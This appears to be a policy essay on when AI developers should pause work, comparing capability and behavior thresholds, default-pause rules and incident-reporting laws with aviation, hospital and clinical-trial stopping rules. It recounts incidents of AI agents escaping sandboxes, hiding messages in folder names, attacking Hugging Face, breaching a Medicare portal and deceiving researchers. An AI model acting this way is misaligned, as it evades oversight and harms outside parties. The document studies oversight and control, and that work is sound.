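A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A behavior threshold is crossed when a model acts in a certain way, such as using a password nobody gave it.

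A capability threshold can trigger safeguards before anything has gone wrong, but the tests may take weeks, and a model may score below its actual ability. A behavior threshold can stop a run within minutes, even if the model is not especially capable, but the behavior has to occur first, and a monitor has to be running to detect it.

The Hugging Face attack shows why a developer needs both capability and behavior thresholds. The agents did their damage while OpenAI was still measuring their capabilities with ExploitGym. A capability threshold could have guided how OpenAI protected the finished model, but OpenAI needed a behavior threshold to protect itself and others from the test.

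Regulators have mostly asked for capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes both main sets of rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The European code of practice calls for measurable levels of risk based on capabilities, with the option to include what a model is inclined to do.

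### Pilots who land anyway

Airlines have had written stopping rules for decades. By a set height, often 1,000 feet above the airport, an aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, the crew must go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away.

Crews rarely follow the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. Between 3% and 4% of all approaches are unstable, and Blajev and Curtis reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. Out of 100,000 approaches, then, roughly 3,500 are unstable, and crews go around in about 100 of these and continue to a landing in the other 3,400.

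These crews know the rule and can read their instruments. But the foundation found that many pilots considered the criteria unrealistically strict, and that managers did little when crews ignored them. Nearly all of these landings end safely, which makes the limit look more excessive each time. A go-around also has risks, because the crew must climb and reconfigure the aircraft close to the ground. The foundation therefore recommended making the criteria more realistic as well as enforcing them. An AI developer whose staff regularly override a threshold should likewise consider both making it more realistic and enforcing it.

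### Nurses who don't make the call

Hospitals use similar rules for patients who are getting worse. In the MERIT trial (*Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System*, 2005), Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team. Any staff member could call the team if a patient met written criteria, such as a pulse above 140 or a systolic blood pressure below 90. They could also call if they were seriously worried about a patient.

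Staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with a team and 5.9 in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The teams may not have helped much, or staff may have called them too rarely for the trial to show a benefit.

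A later Australian study, *What Stops Hospital Clinical Staff from Following Protocols?* (Shearer et al., 2012), helps explain the missing calls. It found that 42% of patients who met the criteria did not get the required response. In most of these cases, staff had recognized that the patient met the criteria and were quite or very concerned. Interviews with 91 of them pointed mainly to social and cultural reasons. They already knew what the threshold was meant to show them, but still had to decide whether to disturb a colleague.

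Giving that decision to somebody else seems to help. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), Escobar and colleagues studied a system at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. Software calculated each patient's risk, and nurses working remotely reviewed the alerts and contacted the emergency team. The death rate within 30 days was about 16% lower than among similar patients before the system started. The hospitals introduced it in stages rather than at random, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

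### How clinical trials decide to stop

Researchers running a clinical trial have to stop if the treatment is harming people, but they shouldn't stop because of a run of bad luck. The more often they check the results, the more likely they are to see such a run. If a treatment has no effect and researchers test for a difference five times during the trial, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive each time, the risk of getting at least one is about 14%.

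They can control this risk by setting stricter limits for the early looks. A common method, named after the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, keeps the total risk at 5%. With five evenly spaced looks, the trial can stop at the first look only if chance would produce such an extreme result at most about five times in a million. By the last look, the limit is about 4%.

An independent committee then compares the results with these limits. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, followed 16,608 women to test whether hormones taken after menopause prevented heart disease. Its committee met every six months. The researchers had required less evidence to stop the trial for harm than to declare a benefit. In May 2002, the breast cancer results for women taking the hormones crossed the limit, and an overall index also suggested that the hormones did more harm than good.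 The committee recommended stopping, and the trial ended after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

The committee had advantages that pilots and nurses lack. Its members were not running the trial, they met on fixed dates to answer this one question, and the limit was already in writing. Pilots and nurses have to interrupt their own work, or a colleague's, and usually nobody asks why they didn't stop. OpenAI's on-call staff were probably in a position more like the nurses'. But a trial's harm builds up over years, while an AI agent can do damage within minutes, so a committee that meets twice a year would be too slow to stop it. Trial committees also use judgment alongside the limits, and they usually advise a sponsor who makes the final decision.

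### What the safety frameworks require

METR's comparison covers 12 AI developers with published safety frameworks. Nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. The table gives the main stopping rules at five developers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have changed since.

| Developer | What calls for a stop | Who judges | What leaves room to continue |
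|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, if Anthropic cannot make a strong case that it is safe | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The duty to delay applies only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | Inadequate safeguards for a "High" capability before release, or a "Critical" one during development | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly risky model without comparable safeguards |
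| Google DeepMind | A "Critical Capability Level" without adequate safeguards | Internal governance bodies | A hold is only one possible response |
| Meta | A critical risk that Meta cannot reduce | Senior leaders | A danger counts only if the model "uniquely" enables it |
| xAI | A failing score on set tests before release | xAI, which assigns staff to own each risk | The company "may" use the thresholds, and has no condition for halting development |

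Nearly all of these are capability thresholds, and in every case the company judges for itself whether it has crossed one. Even Google DeepMind's levels for misalignment describe what a model can do. None of the rules in the table would clearly have required a pause when OpenAI's agents scanned its network for open connections.

xAI's honesty threshold is an exception, because it measures how a model behaves in a test. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a limit for release on a benchmark called MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The model has to lie less than half the time. This is unusually clear, since anyone with the score can tell whether the model passed, but a model that lies in 49% of cases would pass too.

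A limit like this also needs a rule about repeat tests. Suppose a model's true rate of lying is 52% and the test has 1,000 questions. The model would pass by scoring below 50% about one time in ten by luck. If the company tested three slightly different versions with the same true rate and released whichever passed, the chance that at least one would pass is about 27%. Clinical trials have the same problem with repeated looks at the data, and the similar solution here is to decide beforehand how many attempts count.

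### Anthropic's threshold and the missing pause

Anthropic had a stronger stopping rule until February 2026, when it dropped its general promise to pause. The first version of its safety framework required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old framework matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable.

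Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits it to delaying development in two situations involving a model that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that its own is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it must match their safeguards. Anthropic may also pause at any other time.

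If Anthropic and a rival were neck and neck and both had weak safeguards, neither situation would apply, even though a pause might matter most then. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front and make the world less safe. Like other arguments from competition, this is a weak reason to keep running a single test whose agents have escaped.

Many outsiders believed that Anthropic had broken its commitments by revising the policy, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. Both could be right, since Anthropic could have broken its commitments even if some of them were badly designed.

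The threshold for automating AI research then became a test of the new policy. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate. In the second case, AI's own contribution also had to be a plausible cause of the doubling, and further acceleration had to be likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

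Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stays constant or slows. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of AI rapidly improving itself, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The change may well have been sensible, but when a company revises a threshold it is approaching, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new definition is better or more convenient.

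On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR had already considered it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

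Acting on a forecast makes sense here because, as Zinner points out, by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it has already taken place. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

Meeting the threshold also did not require Anthropic to stop. At that point, its plan calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, tests of its models' alignment and safeguards, and reports with outside review. Twenty days later, the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause was voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive still calls a pause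 in AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### OpenAI's severity triggers

OpenAI's capability threshold had a more immediate effect. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that many Astra training and evaluation jobs remained paused until they met the company's strictest security requirements. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, then kept investigating and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. But the Hugging Face attack had just made the danger hard to dismiss, so it is unclear how much the threshold achieved by itself.

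In its August technical report, OpenAI promised a separate set of triggers for misbehavior, with its own response for each level of severity. The triggers would cover attempts to get around security boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents, and circumvention of other companies' security controls. During training, OpenAI would also distinguish misbehavior that requires immediate containment from misbehavior it can correct during the run or before the next one.

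The complete scale does not appear to have been published by early December. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 16, concerns how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases. On September 28, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and was still working on a framework to make this official. Some individual triggers are public:

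| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary | OpenAI pages staff, and its 30-minute rule for pausing applies |
| A model in training reaches the internet | The work stops automatically |
| The monitor blocks a request from a customer's agent | The customer's software gets an error, and OpenAI tells developers to stop further actions in that conversation |

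The internet rule comes from OpenAI's November overview, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The last rule is in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers.

The automatic stop is the best designed of these, because nobody has to decide whether an exception is reasonable. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But on July 19, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the start of the shutdown. Carrying out the order faster saves little of that time if people are still deciding whether to give it.

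Without the full scale, outsiders can't tell whether a case like the June port sweep would now require a pause, or whether staff lowered an alert's severity to avoid one. OpenAI may have a good reason to keep some details private, since a model that learned the exact limits might stay just below them. It could still publish the kinds of behavior at each level and the response each level requires.

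### Whether fixed thresholds age too quickly

Developers object to fixed thresholds mainly because models change faster than the rules. Their own records support this. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and extended the interval to six months. It also concluded that an early threshold for models acting on their own was too low to justify stronger safeguards, and changed it so that reaching it would prompt more testing instead.

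Tests can also become too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that by early 2026 models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the scores could no longer separate one capable model from another. Anthropic acknowledged around that time that ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. OpenAI has had similar trouble. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company considers its original framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

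Anthropic has replaced lists of required controls, which it found "overly rigid", with a requirement to argue that the risk is low. This lets the company use newer evidence and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But the argument can always be adjusted to fit the model, and the people judging it work for the company that wants to release the model. A threshold can still be useful after its test has become too easy if the company agrees in advance to treat the threshold as crossed until it has a harder test.

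Behavior thresholds should go out of date more slowly. A rule against using other people's passwords applies to weak and strong models alike, though the company has to keep improving the monitor that enforces it. New kinds of misbehavior can still fall outside the list. OpenAI's earlier monitor of coding agents had found no scheming or sabotage in real use, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, so the company had little experience in grading such cases. Rules about boundaries cover unexpected behavior better than rules about methods. In July, agents hid messages in folder names, which nobody would have thought to prohibit, but they also crossed a boundary by reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to have no access to it.

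Companies will still have to revise their thresholds, and they could borrow a method from clinical trials. Researchers can change a trial's rules while it is running, but they try to leave the decision to people who have not seen the results so far. Similarly, an AI developer could apply a revised threshold only to models it has not yet begun to test. The developer could then correct a bad threshold without exempting the model that had just crossed it.

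## Advance commitments and the authority to stop

A threshold is useful only if someone stops the work when a model crosses it. Stopping is easier if the company has decided, before any alert arrives, what will happen and who may order it. Such a decision is called a precommitment. One kind is the default pause, a rule that work stops unless someone shows within a set time that the alert is false.

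### What deciding early changes

A default pause reverses the burden of proof. In an earlier example, a manager wanted to be 95% sure of a danger before stopping. Under a default pause, the same manager must be 95% sure that the alert is false before continuing, and so pauses whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being real. This threshold is still above the example's break-even point of 0.4%, which would require being 99.6% sure that the alert is false, but it is much closer than 95%.

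Engineers also need less courage to halt a colleague's run when a rule set in advance requires it. They no longer have to defend a personal judgment, and anyone who lets the run continue has to explain why. This change could matter more than a better monitor, because hospital staff who failed to call the emergency team usually knew that the patient met the criteria and held back for social reasons.

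Advance commitments also shorten the debate during an incident. In Shlegeris's scenario, executives argue about competitors, China and lost research capacity while a model that tried to escape is still running. A company can settle that argument beforehand, so that the people on call only have to decide whether the alert is false.

Airline pilots have a written rule to abandon an unstable approach and go around, but they nearly always land anyway. To land, they only have to continue, while going around takes effort. Likewise, a pause in AI work is the default only if the work stops when nobody does anything.

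### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a default pause for the gravest alerts from the system that monitors its agents' actions and written reasoning. It has four steps:

1. The monitor finds something concerning, and OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
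3. The people it pages may end the experiment immediately.
4. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If the page takes as long as an ordinary notification is allowed to take, up to an hour can pass between detection and pause. On July 11, a pause within an hour would have been soon enough if the monitor had flagged the booby-trapped dataset when an agent built it, 83 minutes before the upload. A pause an hour after the upload would have been too late, because Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board within half an hour.

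If the rule had covered the July 19 alert, responders would have had to pause about five hours before they actually began the shutdown.

If OpenAI is right that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, even a slow response would have been fast enough, as long as it led to a stop.

The published rule leaves much to discretion. OpenAI "expects" a pause but doesn't say what happens if the team continues. It doesn't define "conclusively" or say who decides if the security team is satisfied and the research team isn't. "The relevant activity" could mean one agent, one evaluation or every run of the same model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the expectation applies only to the most severe alerts, so whoever sets an alert's severity also decides whether the expectation applies.

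The rule also applies to only one monitoring system. In June and July, the alerts that reached responders came from other security and monitoring tools, and the May sighting came from a team of people. OpenAI has promised a protocol for escalating employees' concerns, but it has not clearly extended the 30-minute limit to those reports.

It is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. The pause would then happen without anyone having to act, which would help because each of the three paged teams may assume that another is dealing with the alert. But if tapping "acknowledge" counts as a response and cancels the automatic stop, someone can do that half asleep and go back to bed. It would be safer to keep the timer running until a named person has entered a reason for continuing.

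OpenAI is also building a tool to halt all evaluations of a given kind at once. In July, it took nine days after the first stop to find and shut down the last running version of the research model's family.

### Who may stop the work

Toyota gives every worker on the assembly line the power to stop it. Someone who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops by default unless they can fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation, about a minute later. BBC News reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled theirs twice. BBC News attributed the difference to long mistrust between Ford's workers and managers.

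Oil and gas companies commonly give everyone on a site "stop-work authority". Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it on April 20, 2010, when a pressure test gave worrying readings. The crew accepted an explanation that made the readings seem harmless, nobody stopped the job, and the blowout that night killed 11 people. In a survey of the rig owner's crews a few weeks earlier, nearly half said some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

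These are a press comparison and a single disaster, so they can't show how often workers use their authority to stop work. They do suggest that a company has to count the stops, because reading its policy won't tell it whether people feel free to make them. A site with no stops in a year may be very safe, or its workers may be afraid to stop work.

An AI developer could afford many mistaken stops of small jobs. If 1,000 employees can each halt an evaluation, each does so wrongly once every five years, and each mistaken stop costs $20,000, the company loses $4 million a year. The authority to stop is worth that much if it prevents one $500 million loss every 125 years. The tradeoff is much worse if any employee can halt the company's largest training run, because each mistaken stop would cost far more.

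Different people therefore suit different stops:

| Who may stop | What they are suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | One agent, test or session | People may be afraid to use the power |
| On-call staff | Anything that could do harm within hours | They may not understand the model's behavior, or may defer to the team running it |
| Safety committee | A training run or release that can wait days for a decision | It may be able only to advise |
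| Board | Long pauses that management opposes | It meets rarely and depends on management for information |

OpenAI has the last three. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security independently. OpenAI promised clearer decision rights after the Hugging Face attack but had apparently not made them public by early December.

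### Who may start it again

The power to restart should be treated separately from the power to stop, because a stop that ends too soon may prevent nothing. OpenAI's responders had interrupted the dangerous work by July 5, and the evaluations resumed two days later. Rebuilding the package server had also cleared the message board, so the server in use no longer held the clearest sign that agents were cooperating.

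Someone who wants the results of a test should not decide whether it is safe to resume. They could write down what happened and why it won't happen again, and somebody without a stake in the schedule could approve the explanation. OpenAI could not have written a full explanation on July 7.

OpenAI was much stricter after July 20. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload individually before letting it resume. It did not automatically clear hacking evaluations, even low-risk ones. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new, more secure environments, which is sensible because a pause that also stops people from looking for a remedy may last longer than necessary.

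Anthropic set conditions for staff as well as for workloads. After its own agents took unauthorized actions, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Engineers who want to return to their product then have a reason to finish the security work, but also to declare it finished too early, so someone else should check that it is done.

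A restart procedure can also be too strict. In the example from the section on checking, the alert has a 5% chance of being real, a real problem has a 1% chance each hour of causing a $500 million loss, and a pause costs $20,000 an hour. If a check takes one hour, stopping first is worthwhile only when restarting after a false alarm costs less than about $240,000, or 12 hours of lost work. If staff have to wait a week for a committee to approve every restart, they will be right to hesitate before stopping.

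A company could solve this by setting two procedures for restarting work after an alert. If the alert proves false, the on-call engineer can restart the work immediately and record the reason. If the alert was real, or nobody can explain it, the work stays paused until an independent person approves an explanation.

### Auditing whether people follow the rules

Somebody also has to check whether staff follow these procedures, including on nights and weekends. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose using internal auditors, as is standard at listed companies and banks. These auditors work inside the company but report directly to its board. They could examine the models, the systems around them, or the company's governance, including decision rights, escalation, release approvals and the power to override controls.

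Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive of the three. An auditor could pick 20 serious alerts from the past quarter and look up when the monitor paged someone, when the work stopped, who restarted it and what reason they gave. This check needs little knowledge of machine learning and would quickly reveal a rule that people ignore.

According to the same proposal, the results of a governance audit should stay valid for a long time because escalation powers seldom change. That already looks doubtful, since OpenAI changed its escalation and monitoring rules several times between August and November 2026. Gomez and colleagues also cite figures showing that major models came out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three of them. They suggest varying how often audits take place, and combining an internal chief auditor with outside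 specialists to get both independence and expertise.

This design has not been tested as a remedy. Managers sometimes ignore auditors, and an audit finished in October comes too late to stop an agent in July. But the board can learn from the audit how often staff have overridden the pause, before an override leads to a disaster.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work several times in 2026, usually because something had already gone wrong:

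| When | What the company held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July 20–29 | OpenAI's hacking evaluation, then the research model's whole family | The July 19 alert and the link to Hugging Face |
| Summer | Anthropic's hacking tests of unreleased models, and its riskier training environments | Three incidents it disclosed in July |
| By mid-August | Two weeks of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, its largest planned run, and many Astra jobs | The Hugging Face attack and evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
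| September | Training of OpenAI's most advanced model | New safeguards failed to keep a model off the internet |
| September 28 | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal tests |
| November | Start of training for Anthropic's next model | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Some of Anthropic's pauses were brief, but the one covering riskier training environments lasted several weeks. By September 1, the company had resumed most of that training, but some environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand or update the monitoring tools. Axios notes that Anthropic had argued advancing capabilities would not require an immediate pause as long as its safeguards were followed.

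OpenAI paused training in September, and a review after the new safeguards failed also found earlier cases of unauthorized internet access that nobody had detected, according to 凤凰网.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is the most encouraging example of warnings being heeded before an accident. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorized limits and describe its actions accurately. The model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI gave up a launch planned for the following month because of test results, although it had suffered a public failure two months earlier.

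Few of these pauses followed from an advance commitment. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra did, because a threshold in its safety framework called for stronger safeguards. Executives chose most of the others after seeing the problem, and they could decide differently next time. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026), which could make executives more careful about scandals or more reluctant to miss a launch.

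### How much time a pause buys

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He says the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). He calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

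The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. It adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this policy throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day policy would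 delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These two estimates both use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up, so they support each other less than they seem to. Nobody has observed a speedup like the one it models, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models remained before AI reached a dangerous level, as he assumes, the waits would total 84 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer.

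The critics are right that these measures barely slow AI development as a whole, but a short pause can still achieve its purpose if it gives someone time to fix a specific problem. Six weeks may be plenty of time to protect a model's weights better. Switching off an evaluation whose agents are misbehaving can also achieve its purpose without slowing AI development as a whole.

### What makes a commitment hold

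A company is tempted to break a commitment when keeping it becomes expensive. Let *G* be what the company would gain by breaking it, *d* the chance that others find out, and *K* what the company would lose if they did. Leaving conscience aside, it has reason to keep the commitment when:

d × K > G

Suppose using a new model for research during the 14 days is worth $10 million, and exposure would cost Anthropic $200 million in lost customers and staff. The commitment then holds if the chance of exposure is above 5%.

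Publicity raises *K*, because breaking a promise can embarrass a company only if people know about the promise. In hiring, for example, Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. An employer that attracts people with a safety practice could lose them by abandoning it. But in February 2026 Anthropic publicly dropped its general promise to pause, and it survived the criticism. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

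Publicity also does little if outsiders can't see the breach. They can tell whether a company has released a model, but not whether its researchers used one on day ten of a 14-day wait. Outside verification raises *d*. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who could in principle check the logs from the waiting period. They could do the same for OpenAI's 30-minute rule if OpenAI admitted them on similar terms. Their reports will be more credible if the company can't choose which weeks they examine.

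Reciprocity lowers *G*. In an earlier example, competition raised the break-even point from 0.4% to 8%. If rivals pause too, it moves back toward 0.4%. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. But they agreed to an idea, which is much easier than agreeing to stop particular work on a particular date. Reciprocity can also break down, because once one company cheats, the others can use that to justify doing the same.

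Law can raise both *K* and *d*, through penalties and inspections, and it applies to companies that never volunteered. Amodei wants legislation to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and to let the government block dangerous training or internal use. Lifland expects the government's judgments to be contested but still supports the power to block, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interests against their own.

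California's SB 53 already makes a developer's published safety framework binding. OpenAI plans to combine its new safeguards in a revised framework. If that framework includes the 30-minute rule, breaking the rule could become a legal violation, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave it out or to keep the word "expected" in it.

Commitments also cost money when there are no incidents. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the model runs it covers. After a year without an incident, someone will propose cutting that expense. A company that wants its 30-minute rule to last has to protect the monitor's budget too.

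### The case for discretion

A rule can require a stop when stopping is a mistake. Suppose a faulty update makes the monitor flag every run in the company. A strict default pause would halt all of them, including the safety research, even though an engineer could see within minutes that the monitor was at fault. Shutting agents down abruptly can also destroy evidence or leave a half-finished change on a live system. Someone on the spot may know about problems like these that the people who wrote the rule could not have known about.

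Discretion also allows people to stop when no rule requires it. Nobody at OpenAI had written a rule about agents leaving one another notes on a package server, so a responder who stopped only when a rule required it would have let the agents continue. Staff who have a detailed list of stopping conditions may come to treat everything else as permitted.

The case for discretion is stronger for stopping work than for continuing it. An unnecessary stop loses some work, and colleagues will soon complain about it, whereas wrongly continuing may harm outsiders who had no say. The people who decide to continue are also often the ones who wanted the results. A company can therefore let almost anyone stop a small job without giving a reason, and require a written reason from anyone who overrides a pause.

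An override could also expire, for instance after two hours, and the work would stop again unless a second person renewed it. With the faulty monitor, the engineer would write one sentence and everything would be running again within minutes. On June 27, the on-call staff would have had to explain in writing why agents moving through OpenAI's own network should be allowed to continue, and someone else would have had to agree.

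## Outside pressure when a warning stalls inside

When nobody inside a company acts on a warning, someone outside may still force it to respond. The victim may be the outsider who acts fastest. Hugging Face cut OpenAI's agents off from its systems on July 13, as METR confirmed from the transcripts, six days before OpenAI began to stop them. Regulators, evaluators and the public tend to learn of a problem weeks or months later. They can rarely stop the agent that caused it, but they may influence what the company does next.

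Outside warnings can stall too. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from sandboxes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI had given METR models and internal information for the report, and two months after its publication, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox.

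### What developers must report by law

Developers of the most advanced models have to report certain incidents to a government, whether or not their managers want to. Kodama and Chen summarize the rules in California and the EU. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, covers New York's. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act sets out the fines in the EU.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
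|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or injury after a loss of control or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Much the same | (a) Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; (b) a serious cybersecurity breach; (c) a death; (d) serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
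| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | (a) 2 days; (b) 5 days; (c) 10 days; (d) 15 days |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, plus the police or a similar agency within the 24 hours | European AI Office |
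| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California and New York law define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most known misbehavior by AI agents falls far below that. The Hugging Face attack would probably require a report only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether they had, which means a developer makes the initial decision about whether it must file a report, even when it would rather not file one.

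The American fines are small for companies of this size. Under the rule in the previous section, complying pays only if the expected cost of exposure exceeds the gain from staying quiet. If silence is worth $5 million, a $1 million fine is too small even if exposure is certain. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $10 billion is $300 million, and a 2% chance of paying it would outweigh that gain.

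Under SB 53, reproduced by CounselStack, incident reports made to California are exempt from public records requests, and the state will produce only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. Members of the public, including victims, can also report incidents, but the state has to review only developers' reports. The state office that receives the reports also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

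### How long Australia waited to hear about the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

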